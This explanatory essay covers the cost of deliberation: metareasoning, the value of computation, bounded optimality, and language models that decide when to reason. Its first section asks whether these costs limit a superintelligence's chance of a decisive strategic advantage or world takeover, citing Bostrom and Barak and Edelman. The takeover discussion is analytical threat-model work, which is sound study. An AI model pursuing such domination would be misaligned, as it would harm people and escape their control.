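# Do the costs of deliberation limit how much advantage greater intelligence confers?

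## What does it mean for thinking to have a cost, and what counts as an advantage?

Deliberation is the computation an agent does before it acts, to choose a better action. It takes time, and delay often matters because prices move, rivals act or patients get worse. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the cost of deliberation since the 1950s, mostly to work out how an agent with limited time ought to think. This cost is also relevant to how much advantage a more intelligent agent has over a less intelligent one, and therefore to how much a superintelligent machine would have over people. Part of that advantage would come from finding better actions, but a better action may be worth nothing if it is found too late.

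US Airways Flight 1549 is an example. On 15 January 2009, geese struck the aircraft soon after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. Three and a half minutes later the captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010) used a simulator to test whether the crew could have returned to a runway. In 8 of 15 usable runs, the pilot landed at an airport after turning towards it immediately. But those pilots knew about the emergency in advance. The landing failed in the one run with a 35-second delay, which represented the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do.

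One run is weak evidence, but a separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, fed the flight's recorded data into a program that plans landings without engine power. A turn 4 seconds after the aircraft reached its greatest height would have brought it to the runway that best suited the wind. After 8 seconds that runway was out of reach, and the best one left had a tailwind. After 12 seconds only one runway remained, with a crosswind and little margin, and after 16 seconds no runway was within reach.

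The program found each plan in less than a second, so a faster thinker might still have been able to reach the runways that the delay put out of the crew's reach. The comparison somewhat favors the program, which had no model of the terrain and only one kind of problem to solve, while the captain also had to weigh the consequences of a failed attempt over Manhattan. Still, slow deliberation made the best answer useless, so fast deliberation would have been very valuable.

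### Time cost, deadlines and quality curves

Decision theory evaluates a choice by its expected utility. Utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, or the sum of pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. If utility is just money, that gamble has an expected utility of 5, which falls to 0 if the chance of losing rises to two thirds.

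A perfectly rational agent would, at every instant, take the action with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. Its example is a chess program that is certain to pick the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The crew of Flight 1549 faced a milder version of this problem. Their three-page checklist for the loss of both engines assumed a failure above 20,000 feet. They got through about a third of it, so they never reached the instructions for landing on water, which came at the end.

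Delay can reduce the value of an action gradually or all at once. Under Russell and Subramanian's fixed time cost c, an action taken at t₂ instead of an earlier time t₁ is worth c(t₂ − t₁) less. Keeping a taxi waiting is roughly like this, though nobody can go on losing utility at a steady rate for ever. With a deadline, an action is worth the same at any moment beforehand and achieves nothing afterwards. Often the agent does not know when the deadline will fall. A researcher who keeps polishing a paper may improve it, or may find that someone else has published first. The crew of Flight 1549 faced a series of deadlines, one for each runway, and knew none of them exactly. In all these settings, time pressure means how little thinking an agent can do before delay becomes harmful.

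An agent's quality curve, which the technical literature calls a performance profile, gives the quality of its best available action as a function of how long it has thought. Suppose an agent has three methods for solving a problem. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the agent runs them one after another and keeps the best answer so far, its curve is at 0.2 from second 2, 0.5 from second 7 and 0.7 from second 14. A deadline at second 10 leaves it with 0.5. The curve never falls, because the agent can always use an earlier answer. But when delay has a cost, quality minus that cost can fall, and the agent should stop when further thought would cost more than it can expect to gain.

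### Simon and Good

The idea that a theory of rational choice should include this cost goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economists had assumed an agent who could compute the best of all available options. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. He treated limited computing capacity as a constraint on what an organism can do, just like an animal's top speed. In one of his examples, a house seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can set an acceptable price in advance and take the first offer that meets it.

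Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this programme in 1957. Two decades later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he argued that prescribing the best solution to a problem is useless if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. For example, a salesman who has to visit many cities has a shortest route, but there are too many routes to check them all, so a useful theory has to describe good procedures for finding good routes.

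In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good put the idea in terms closer to decision theory. He distinguished ordinary, "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian). Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, had raised the difficulty a few years earlier with an example. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

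Simon thought, if anything, that intelligence matters more when thinking has a cost, and none of this work implies that it matters less. He described the study of bounded rationality as concerned with systems in which "effectiveness in computation is one of the most important weapons of survival." Efficient thinking is valuable because computation is scarce, and an agent that could compute everything instantly and without using any resources would gain nothing from it.

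### Ways of being more intelligent

"More intelligent" can mean several things, and the effect of a deadline depends on which is meant. An agent may think faster, taking more steps per second. Its quality curve then keeps the same shape but is compressed in time, so the agent reaches every level of quality sooner.

An agent may also get more from each step. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. No realistic gain in speed would make up for a difference that large.

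Agents can also differ in their ceiling, the quality they reach with unlimited time. One agent may find answers that another never would. Whether a higher ceiling helps depends on how much time the agent has. Suppose a shallow thinker reaches quality 0.7 after one minute and improves no further, while a deeper thinker reaches 0.4 after one minute and 0.9 after ten. The deeper thinker does worse with a one-minute deadline and better with a ten-minute one.

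Finally, an agent may run many copies of itself. Together the copies take more steps per second, but no single chain of thought gets faster, so they help most with problems that can be split into parts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so it corresponds to the faster thinker. His collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the reading notes *Superintelligence 5*, it is especially good at tasks that it can split into parts and complete in parallel, and it improves when someone adds intellects or organises them better. This category includes the many copies, though the intellects need not be copies of one another. His quality superintelligence is the nearest match to a higher ceiling. Getting more from each step works like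 extra speed if it only shortens the search, and like extra quality if it makes new answers reachable.

Bostrom's third category also includes a speed condition. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry defines such a system as at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A machine that thought more deeply than any human but took a year over each answer would not qualify. Deadlines would hurt that kind of machine most, so an argument that the time deliberation takes severely handicaps deep, slow thinkers does not automatically apply to the systems Bostrom had in mind.

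The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, do not accept quality superintelligence as a category of its own. They compare speed superintelligence to a processor's clock speed and collective superintelligence to massive parallelism, but they call the quality kind "not well defined" and suppose that it emerges once speed and parallelism pass some threshold. If they are right, an agent can raise its ceiling with enough computation, and the time that computation takes matters even more.

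### Payoff and the chance of winning

An agent's advantage can mean how much more utility it gets than a weaker agent would in the same situation. This is the natural measure for a doctor choosing a treatment or a pilot choosing a runway. In a contest, the chance of beating a rival may matter more, and the two measures can differ. A firm may value a contract only one per cent more accurately than its competitor, but if it wins by bidding slightly lower, it gets all of the business.

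Chess players measure the second kind of advantage with Elo ratings, on which the difference between two players predicts the result between them. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 70 points gives about 0.60. Over a hundred games that could mean 60 wins and 40 losses, or 20 wins and 80 draws without a single loss, so an expected score is not quite a probability of winning.

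The formula also shows how easily the choice of measure can make returns appear to fall. Against a fixed opponent of initially equal strength, a player who gains 400 points goes from an expected score of 0.50 to 0.91. Another 400 points raises it only to 0.99, because no score can exceed 1. Someone who looked only at results against that opponent would conclude that getting better at chess had almost stopped helping, but the second gain could raise the score much more against a stronger opponent.

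### The claim in three versions

The thought that costly deliberation limits the advantage of intelligence can mean at least three things:

- *Diminishing returns:* each addition to an agent's intelligence improves its outcomes by less than the one before.
- *Convergence:* time pressure makes strong and weak agents perform alike.
- *No decisive lead:* no agent could use greater intelligence to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

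People slide from one to the next, but none of the steps is valid as it stands.

The claim that returns diminish is the weakest of the claims, and whether it holds depends on how increases in computing power are measured. If quality rises with the logarithm of computing power, each added processor helps less than the last, but each doubling helps by the same amount and the total gain has no upper limit.

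Diminishing returns do not make agents converge either. Suppose an agent that thinks at speed s for t seconds reaches quality st/(1 + st), which climbs towards 1 ever more slowly. At any given t, each extra unit of speed adds less quality than the one before. Compare an agent of speed 1 with an agent of speed 4. Given ten seconds, they reach about 0.91 and 0.98, a gap of 0.07. Given one second, they reach 0.50 and 0.80, so time pressure has widened the gap to 0.30. They converge only when time pressure becomes extreme. After a hundredth of a second, both are close to zero because neither has had time to think much.

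Even if convergence were true, it would not rule out a decisive lead. Convergence concerns decisions under time pressure, and an agent may face many others that it can think about for as long as it wants, such as what to build and when to force a confrontation. Small differences also add up. If the stronger side wins each round of a contest with probability 0.55, it wins the majority of 101 independent rounds about 84 per cent of the time. A side can also lead without making better decisions, for example by starting with a much larger army.

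Barak and Edelman defend claims close to the first and the last of the three without relying on convergence. They expect "diminishing returns" to superior information processing in long-term strategy, and they doubt that an AI would have an insurmountable advantage there. Their reason is that the world is chaotic and becomes unpredictable beyond some horizon, even if thinking takes no time. Their case against a decisive lead also uses the premise that the AI's human opponents would have AI tools of their own, which is about who holds which resources, not about how much thinking is worth.

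## When is another step of thinking worth its cost?

To know when to stop thinking, an agent has to estimate what a computation will gain before it has done it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard measure in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and called it the value of computation. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c.

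An action's value here is its expected utility given the agent's beliefs at that point, and E averages over the possible results of c.

If the agent interprets results correctly, the expected gain from another step of thinking cannot be negative before subtracting its cost, because the agent can keep its earlier choice. The gain is zero if no possible result would change that choice, so a computation that only makes the agent more confident in its choice is a waste of time.

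Under the stopping rule in Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the agent therefore keeps doing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then takes the action that looks best. Russell tested the rule in the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. With alpha-beta looking six moves ahead, Russell's program won six games out of eight. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are very few, and the comparison leaves out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine. But because it examined about one-sixtieth as many positions, it could spend many times as long on each without taking more time overall.

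Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, developed a parallel measure and applied it to the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately, because delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is not, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of a disease such as pneumonia. A computer can calculate the probability of respiratory failure, but an exact calculation may take too long. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability is above some threshold. If the computer's rough estimate is far above the threshold and unlikely to fall below it, more computation is pointless. Near the threshold, more computation could change the recommendation, and the computer has to weigh that possibility against the harm of delay,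 which affects the patient only if she needs the ventilator.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a safe option worth 0.6 and a risky option worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The risky option has an expected value of 0.5, so without further thought the agent takes the safe one.

Now suppose the agent can check the risky option first. Half the time, a perfect check shows that the option is good, and the agent takes it and gets 1. Otherwise the agent takes the safe option and gets 0.6. The average is 0.8, which is 0.2 more than without the check. If the check is right 80 per cent of the time, favourable and unfavourable results are still equally likely. After a favourable result the risky option is worth 0.8, and after an unfavourable one the agent takes the safe 0.6. The average is 0.7, so this check adds 0.1.

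If a check is right 55 per cent of the time, a favourable result raises the expected value of the risky option to only 0.55, which is still below the safe option's 0.6. The agent would take the safe option whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the check.

But several such checks can have value together. If the checks err independently, two favourable results raise the risky option to 0.599, just short of the safe one. Three raise it to about 0.65, and the agent chooses it instead. All three are favourable about 13 per cent of the time, so the three checks together gain about 0.006. An agent that stops at the first unfavourable result needs only 1.75 checks on average, so this plan is worthwhile if each check costs less than about 0.0034. An agent that considers only the next check can therefore stop too early. In this case it would never start, because one check on its own is worthless.

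### When the first steps gain nothing

The example also shows that returns to thinking can increase before they diminish. A hundred of the 55 per cent checks would together gain about 0.12, more than a single 80 per cent check. If a deadline left time for only one 55 per cent check, doubling the agent's speed would allow two and gain nothing. If it left time for 50, doubling the agent's speed would gain about 0.04. Someone who saw only the doubling from one check to two might conclude that speed was useless for this decision.

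The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a general version of this result in 1984, showing that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If the information is useful, its marginal value must then rise over some range, as Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Under these conditions nobody buys small quantities of information, and as its price falls, demand jumps from zero to a substantial amount.

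The theorem is about information, whereas a computation may only work out the consequences of what an agent already knows. But an agent that cannot foresee the result can value the computation the same way it values new information. In either case, an agent that clearly prefers one action will not change its mind because of a result that barely moves its beliefs.

These conditions do not always hold. If the safe option in the example were worth 0.5, the agent would start out indifferent, and a single 55 per cent check would gain 0.025. A little thought can also help if it might give a conclusive answer. In the original example, a computation with a 1 per cent chance of settling whether the risky option is good would gain 0.002, or 1 per cent of what the perfect check gains.

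Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, generalizes this kind of exception into a reply. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful information of any given amount. Under that assumption, information never has increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. Roughly, an agent limited to half the information from a full investigation could toss a coin and investigate only on heads. That would give it half the full gain on average, so half the information must be worth at least half as much as all of it. Whitmeyer also shows that if the agent instead gets the least useful information of any given amount, the first small amounts are almost always worthless.

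Whether the first steps are worthwhile therefore depends partly on how freely an agent can choose what to compute. Real algorithms often restrict that choice. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, note that many algorithms have a setup phase in which the answer does not improve. Gains can also resume after stopping. A program looking for a short route through many cities may get stuck when it changes two links at a time, then make progress again when it changes three. A better thinker might have an advantage just by knowing which computations could settle the question.

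### Stopping as a sequence of decisions

An agent has to value whole sequences of computations to avoid stopping too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each state is a state of belief that records the results of the computations so far. In each state the agent can either run another computation, which moves it to a new belief state and subtracts c from its payoff, or stop and take the action that looks best. The optimal policy maximises the expected value of the final action minus c times the expected number of computations.

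The value of a computation now includes the value of being able to continue afterwards. In the worked example, the first 55 per cent check now has a positive value if checks take little enough effort, because its result could be the first of three favourable ones.

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.2, so at a cost of 0.001 per check an optimal agent would do at most 200 checks on average. A single run can be much longer. If the evidence keeps alternating between favourable and unfavourable, the agent's belief keeps returning to where it began, and if another computation was worthwhile then, it still is. Very long runs are very unlikely, but the total cost of an optimal agent's computations can still exceed what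 the decision was worth.

They also prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for another computation, the optimal policy does too. The rule can therefore make an agent stop too soon but never think for too long. They tested a rule that looks further ahead in Go, on a small 9×9 board. It ended the search when more simulated games seemed unlikely to change the move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program using this rule won 64 per cent of its games against a version with the usual search method. The rule helped most at intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were very few, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

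*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the one-step rule loses when an agent only has to decide when to stop deliberating. A simulated agent had to predict which of two outcomes would happen, such as a stock going up or down. It could take up to 29 steps of deliberation, each of which had a fixed cost and produced one piece of evidence for one of the outcomes. A correct prediction earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1.

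The problem is small enough that the team could compute the optimal policy exactly. They compared it with the one-step rule and with a rule that the agent learned. The learned rule estimated the value of another step from a weighted combination of the gain from a single step, the gain from perfect information and the cost, with weights set by training. It earned at most 5.19 per cent less than the optimal policy, and at costs above 0.0025 per step the difference was not statistically significant. On average it did 20.3 per cent better than the one-step rule. When the optimal policy took more than one step, this advantage ranged from 6.78 to 35.8 per cent.

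A short calculation shows why the one-step rule does so badly here. If the agent starts out thinking that every underlying frequency of the two outcomes is equally likely, its prediction after one observation is right with probability 2/3. A second observation can either confirm the prediction or produce a tie, and neither is a reason to change it. The one-step gain is therefore zero, and the agent stops, however little effort the next observation would take. With unlimited observations it would be right with probability 3/4, and its expected reward, before subtracting anything for the effort of observing, would be 0.5 instead of 0.33.

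The learned rule takes almost no time to apply, but training it took more than a million simulated predictions. That much computation is a small burden if the agent can do it in advance and then face many similar decisions.

### Deciding how to think also takes time

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to do and when to stop. It is also computation, so an agent that tried to do it optimally would have to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

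Conitzer and Sandholm showed that even the first level of this regress can be very hard. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has five hours, from midnight until 5 a.m., to plan its delivery routes in three cities. An algorithm can improve the routes in each city, and the company knows exactly how much it would save after any amount of computing. It can save at most 2.5 units in the time it has, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. A sixth hour would change the whole plan, because the savings in the third city rise sharply at the end and spending all six hours there would save 4 units.

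Finding the best division of time in problems like this is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. If every quality curve had diminishing returns throughout, dividing the time would be easy, since the agent could keep giving the next unit to whichever problem would gain most from it. The flat stretches that make a one-step rule stop too early also make it hard to plan how to divide the time.

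Choosing what to think about is also hard because the results are uncertain. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot that can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites but has time for only some of the available tests. In their example, it should test for silver first, then for gold if the result is positive or copper if it is negative. In general, choosing what to test first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when each option needs only one simple test. Choosing tests to work out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in a class that contains all the NP-complete ones.

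These results apply to every agent, including a superintelligent one, but they concern the worst case and the exact optimum. They do not show how much an agent loses by using a rough rule to choose its computations. If that loss differs between agents, choosing computations well is another way for a stronger agent to gain an advantage.

One answer to the regress is bounded optimality, which compares whole programs running on a given machine and so counts time spent on metareasoning like any other time. Another is to use a metareasoning rule that takes so little computation that optimising it would gain little.

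In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin and colleagues (2015) proved that optimal metareasoning about a planning problem is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. But the method in their proof may have to solve the planning problem completely before it can determine how long to spend on it. They used a simpler rule in practice, which assumes that the agent will think for at most one more step and that this step will improve its plan by no more than the last one did. The time this rule takes grows only linearly with the number of available actions.

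They tested the rule on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid. When the agent stayed in place while it thought, the rule did better than every fixed amount of planning they tried, even though they had tuned those amounts to the task. When thinking carried a large penalty at the starting point, the agent moved away quickly and did most of its thinking elsewhere.

The rule failed when the wind carried the agent away from its goal while it thought. The agent sometimes drifted into unfamiliar places where it had to think again, which made it drift further. In that setting, a short, fixed amount of thinking at the start was close to optimal. The rule did much better on a similar grid with more ways to recover. Lin and colleagues also tried looking several thinking steps ahead, but their prediction errors accumulated and the agent performed poorly. A one-step rule can therefore be the better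 choice in practice, especially if the agent applies it again after every move, which gives it more chances to think.

### Language models that decide when to reason

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning uses more tokens, the pieces of text they produce one at a time. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) built the value of computation into training by scoring each piece of reasoning on how much more likely it made the model to give the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the team trained it on those with above-average scores. Compared with a method that rewarded only correct answers, this cut the average output of an 8-billion-parameter model from 215 tokens to 146. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.5 against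 61.9 per cent.

Deciding whether to reason can take even less computation. In the systems below it takes a single token, which ends the regress of deliberating about whether to deliberate. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to choose with its first token between answering at once, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. On a set of competition mathematics problems it used 41 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. On easier school problems it used 76 per cent fewer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, trained only that first choice, which took about 2 per cent of the training computation of earlier methods.

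Such a choice is useful only if it depends on how hard the problem is. In the experiments in *DyCon* (2026), models that skipped their reasoning lost little accuracy on easy problems and much more on hard ones. But Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, report that longer reasoning is often unrelated to correctness and can even reduce it. An ideal agent would never expect extra computation to leave it worse off if that computation used no time or other resources, but a real agent can reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang, Xia and colleagues also found that models have usable information about when to stop, which the usual way of generating text hides.

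Models do much worse when several questions compete for the same budget, as in the newspaper example. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each worth a set number of points, with one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly answered the questions in order and used too much of the budget on the early ones. In the longest exams, the amount of reasoning a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its points. Five open-weight models seriously attempted 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40 per cent in the longest. Models prompted to plan spread their effort more evenly but still did not favour questions worth more points. Stronger models may do better, since none of the five had more than 32 billion parameters and the only others tested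 were two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5.5 and other strong models by making metareasoning a separate job. A controller reviews what the agent has found so far, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth its cost and assigns the work to other model calls. The controller's own calls count against the same budget. On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct computer programs, the system with GPT-5.5 passed 71.5 per cent of the tests. An agent that had the same workers and budget but chose each step in a single call passed 63.7 per cent, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0 per cent. The lead was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.8. The system passed 67.2 per cent with that model, and Anthropic's Claude Code passed 65.5 per cent.

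The controller kept improving results at large budgets after the simpler agent had levelled off, but at small budgets its overhead could make results worse. The budget limited model calls rather than time, but a tight deadline would create the same problem. An agent with very little time cannot do much explicit metareasoning, and would do better with a quick rule learned beforehand.

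## How well can an agent do on a given machine, and what does a faster machine buy?

A quick rule learned beforehand will sometimes pick an action that longer thought would have rejected. The best program the agent's machine can run may still include that rule, because a program that took the time to catch those mistakes might more often act too late. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian based their theory of bounded optimality on this comparison between whole programs, and the theory can also be used to work out what an agent gains from a faster machine.

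### The best program a machine can run

The theory separates an agent's behaviour from the program that produces it. An agent function gives the agent's action at each instant for every possible history of observations. The action can be to do nothing, as it usually is while the agent is still thinking. A program l running on a machine M produces one agent function. Many agent functions cannot be produced by any program on M, because M cannot compute the required action before the next observation arrives. This restriction is much tighter than computability, which only requires that some program eventually gives the right output.

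V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E, or the expected utility if the environment is uncertain. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run,

where argmax picks out the program with the highest value. A perfectly rational agent would instead have the best of all agent functions, including those that no program on M can produce.

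No program on an ordinary computer can play tournament chess with perfect rationality. A program that is certain to find the right move takes far too long, so it loses on time.

By contrast, a bounded-optimal chess program must exist, because a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs. That number is 2^(2^26), which has about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these programs play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result under tournament conditions. However, Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for any large set of programs.

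*Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) argues that when a machine cannot compute what it ought to do, no single action counts as the rational one, so we should ask how to program the machine to do best on average over the decisions it will face. A player running that program is bounded-optimal. It can still make a bad move, because every program that would have avoided the move might lose more elsewhere.

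Speed is only one of the limits on a machine. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with a finite number of internal states. This agent acts once per step however much computation the choice takes, so a faster machine would not help it. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, speed matters because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

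### Known deadlines and known costs

The simplest agents in the theory choose from a set of decision rules. Rule i takes time tᵢ and recommends an action of expected quality qᵢ. The agent faces a series of separate episodes and ends each one by acting.

With a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If the value of the result instead falls by a fixed amount c per unit of time, the best program runs only the rule with the highest qᵢ − ctᵢ, where qᵢ is the rule's quality and tᵢ is its running time. Russell and Subramanian prove both results. They hold because the agent knows in advance how long each rule takes and how good it is, so running a worse rule first would only use up time.

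The three methods described earlier, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, are their example. On a machine twice as fast, the rules take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. How much the agent gains from the faster machine depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Best quality, original machine | Best quality, double speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
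| 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 seconds | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 20 seconds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

At 2.2 seconds the faster machine still cannot finish the second rule. At 20 seconds both machines can finish the best available rule with time to spare. This result depends as much on the set of rules as on speed. If the agent also had a rule of quality 0.9 that took 30 seconds, only the faster machine could finish it within 20 seconds, and doubling the speed would again gain 0.2.

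The agent also has to change its program to get these gains. With a 3-second deadline, the best program on the original machine is the 2-second rule. The faster machine finishes that rule in 1 second, but the action is still worth 0.2 because acting early adds no value. The entire 0.3 gain comes from switching to a rule that took too long on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs stay much the same over fairly wide ranges of speed, except on machines so small that a slight change alters the best design or so powerful that they can compute the ideal decision.

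With a fixed time cost per second, even the old program benefits from a faster machine, because finishing sooner saves utility. Suppose that acting without thinking is worth 0. All three rules deliver 0.1 of quality per second on the original machine, so the slowest rule is best there if a second of delay costs less than 0.1, and thinking is not worthwhile if it costs more. Doubling the speed raises the agent's net payoff from 0.35 to 0.525 at a cost of 0.05 per second, from 0 to 0.35 at 0.1, and from 0 to 0.175 at 0.15. At 0.2 or above, the agent gains nothing. Speed is therefore most valuable here when the slower agent is indifferent between thinking and acting immediately.

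Further doublings of speed help less. At a cost of 0.05, the original machine loses 0.35 to delay, and each doubling halves the remaining loss. The successive gains are therefore 0.175, 0.0875 and so on, and the agent can never get more than 0.7, however fast its machine.

### Preparing for an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian analyse uncertain deadlines where the agent gets a signal at the deadline and can act at once on its best answer so far. Running several rules in order of quality can then make sense, because a short rule gives the agent an answer to use if the signal comes early.

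Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. As before, running the three rules in order gives 0.2 from second 2 and 0.5 from second 7. The deadline falls between those two times with probability 0.5 and after second 7 with probability 0.3, so the program is worth 0.25. Running only the slowest rule is worth 0.21, because it finishes in time with probability 0.3. No sequence of these rules is worth more than 0.25.

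In this example, an agent told the deadline at the start of each episode could pick the right rule every time and would average 0.37. With a machine twice as fast, the agent would average 0.455 without knowing the deadline. A second doubling of speed would add about 0.12 and a third about 0.06.

Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences in a simulation of a mail-sorting machine. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to read each handwritten postcode before the next letter comes. If it has no usable answer by then, it sends the letter to a reject bin. The real sorter they modelled used a single neural network, but they gave the simulated one a choice of 40, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t).

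With an average of six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks earned about 7 per cent more utility per second than the best single network. Both ran on the same machine, so the gain came entirely from a better program. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because if a letter arrived early, a short network had usually already produced an answer. In a separate test, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds but the gaps were made more variable. The sequence's performance hardly changed, so its lead over the best single network grew.

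The 7 per cent depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which rises very steeply at first. A network is right 59 per cent of the time after one second and 99 per cent after five. The designer also has to find the best sequence of networks. With 40 networks there are about a trillion sequences in increasing order of quality, but Russell and Subramanian give a method that finds the best one without checking them all. The designer does this work once, before any letters arrive, if the distribution of arrival times is known and doesn't change.

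Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to handle unknown deadlines. They cut off its reasoning on mathematics problems after 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and had it answer each time. They rewarded it for its average score over the four cut-offs, which is roughly the area under its quality curve. It did better at every budget than the same model trained with a standard method that rewarded only the final answer.

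Only part of this gain came from preparing for interruptions. Qi and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, and a version they rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat the standard method at every budget. Giving equal weight to all four cut-offs helped most at small budgets. At large budgets their versions performed about equally well, so improving the early answers barely reduced final accuracy.

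### A program for every deadline

A sequence built for one distribution of deadlines may be a poor choice for another. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k and in all sufficiently complex environments, the program on a machine k times faster does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Computer scientists judge algorithms in a similar way when they ignore constant factors in running time.

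The definition speeds up the machine rather than giving the program more time. The difference matters because these programs control how long they run, and delay hurts their performance. If the environment keeps changing while a program runs, giving it k times longer does not make up for running k times slower.

Under this looser standard, one program can serve for every deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer. With the three rules, it runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the 2-second rule for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and the 7-second rule for the 8-second deadline. On a machine four times faster, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. An agent on the original machine needs 2 seconds and 7 seconds for the same results, even if it knows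 the deadline and picks the right rule immediately.

The factor of four arises because the agent spends time on short runs that longer ones replace, and on a run it can't finish. Suppose it runs a method for 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, starting from scratch each time. The 8-second run would finish at second 15. If the signal comes just before that, the agent has to fall back on its 4-second run, although it has been thinking for almost 15 seconds. The two shorter runs took 3 of those seconds, and the unfinished run took almost 8. As the runs get longer, the worst-case ratio of elapsed time to useful time approaches 4. Just after a run finishes, the ratio is only about 2.

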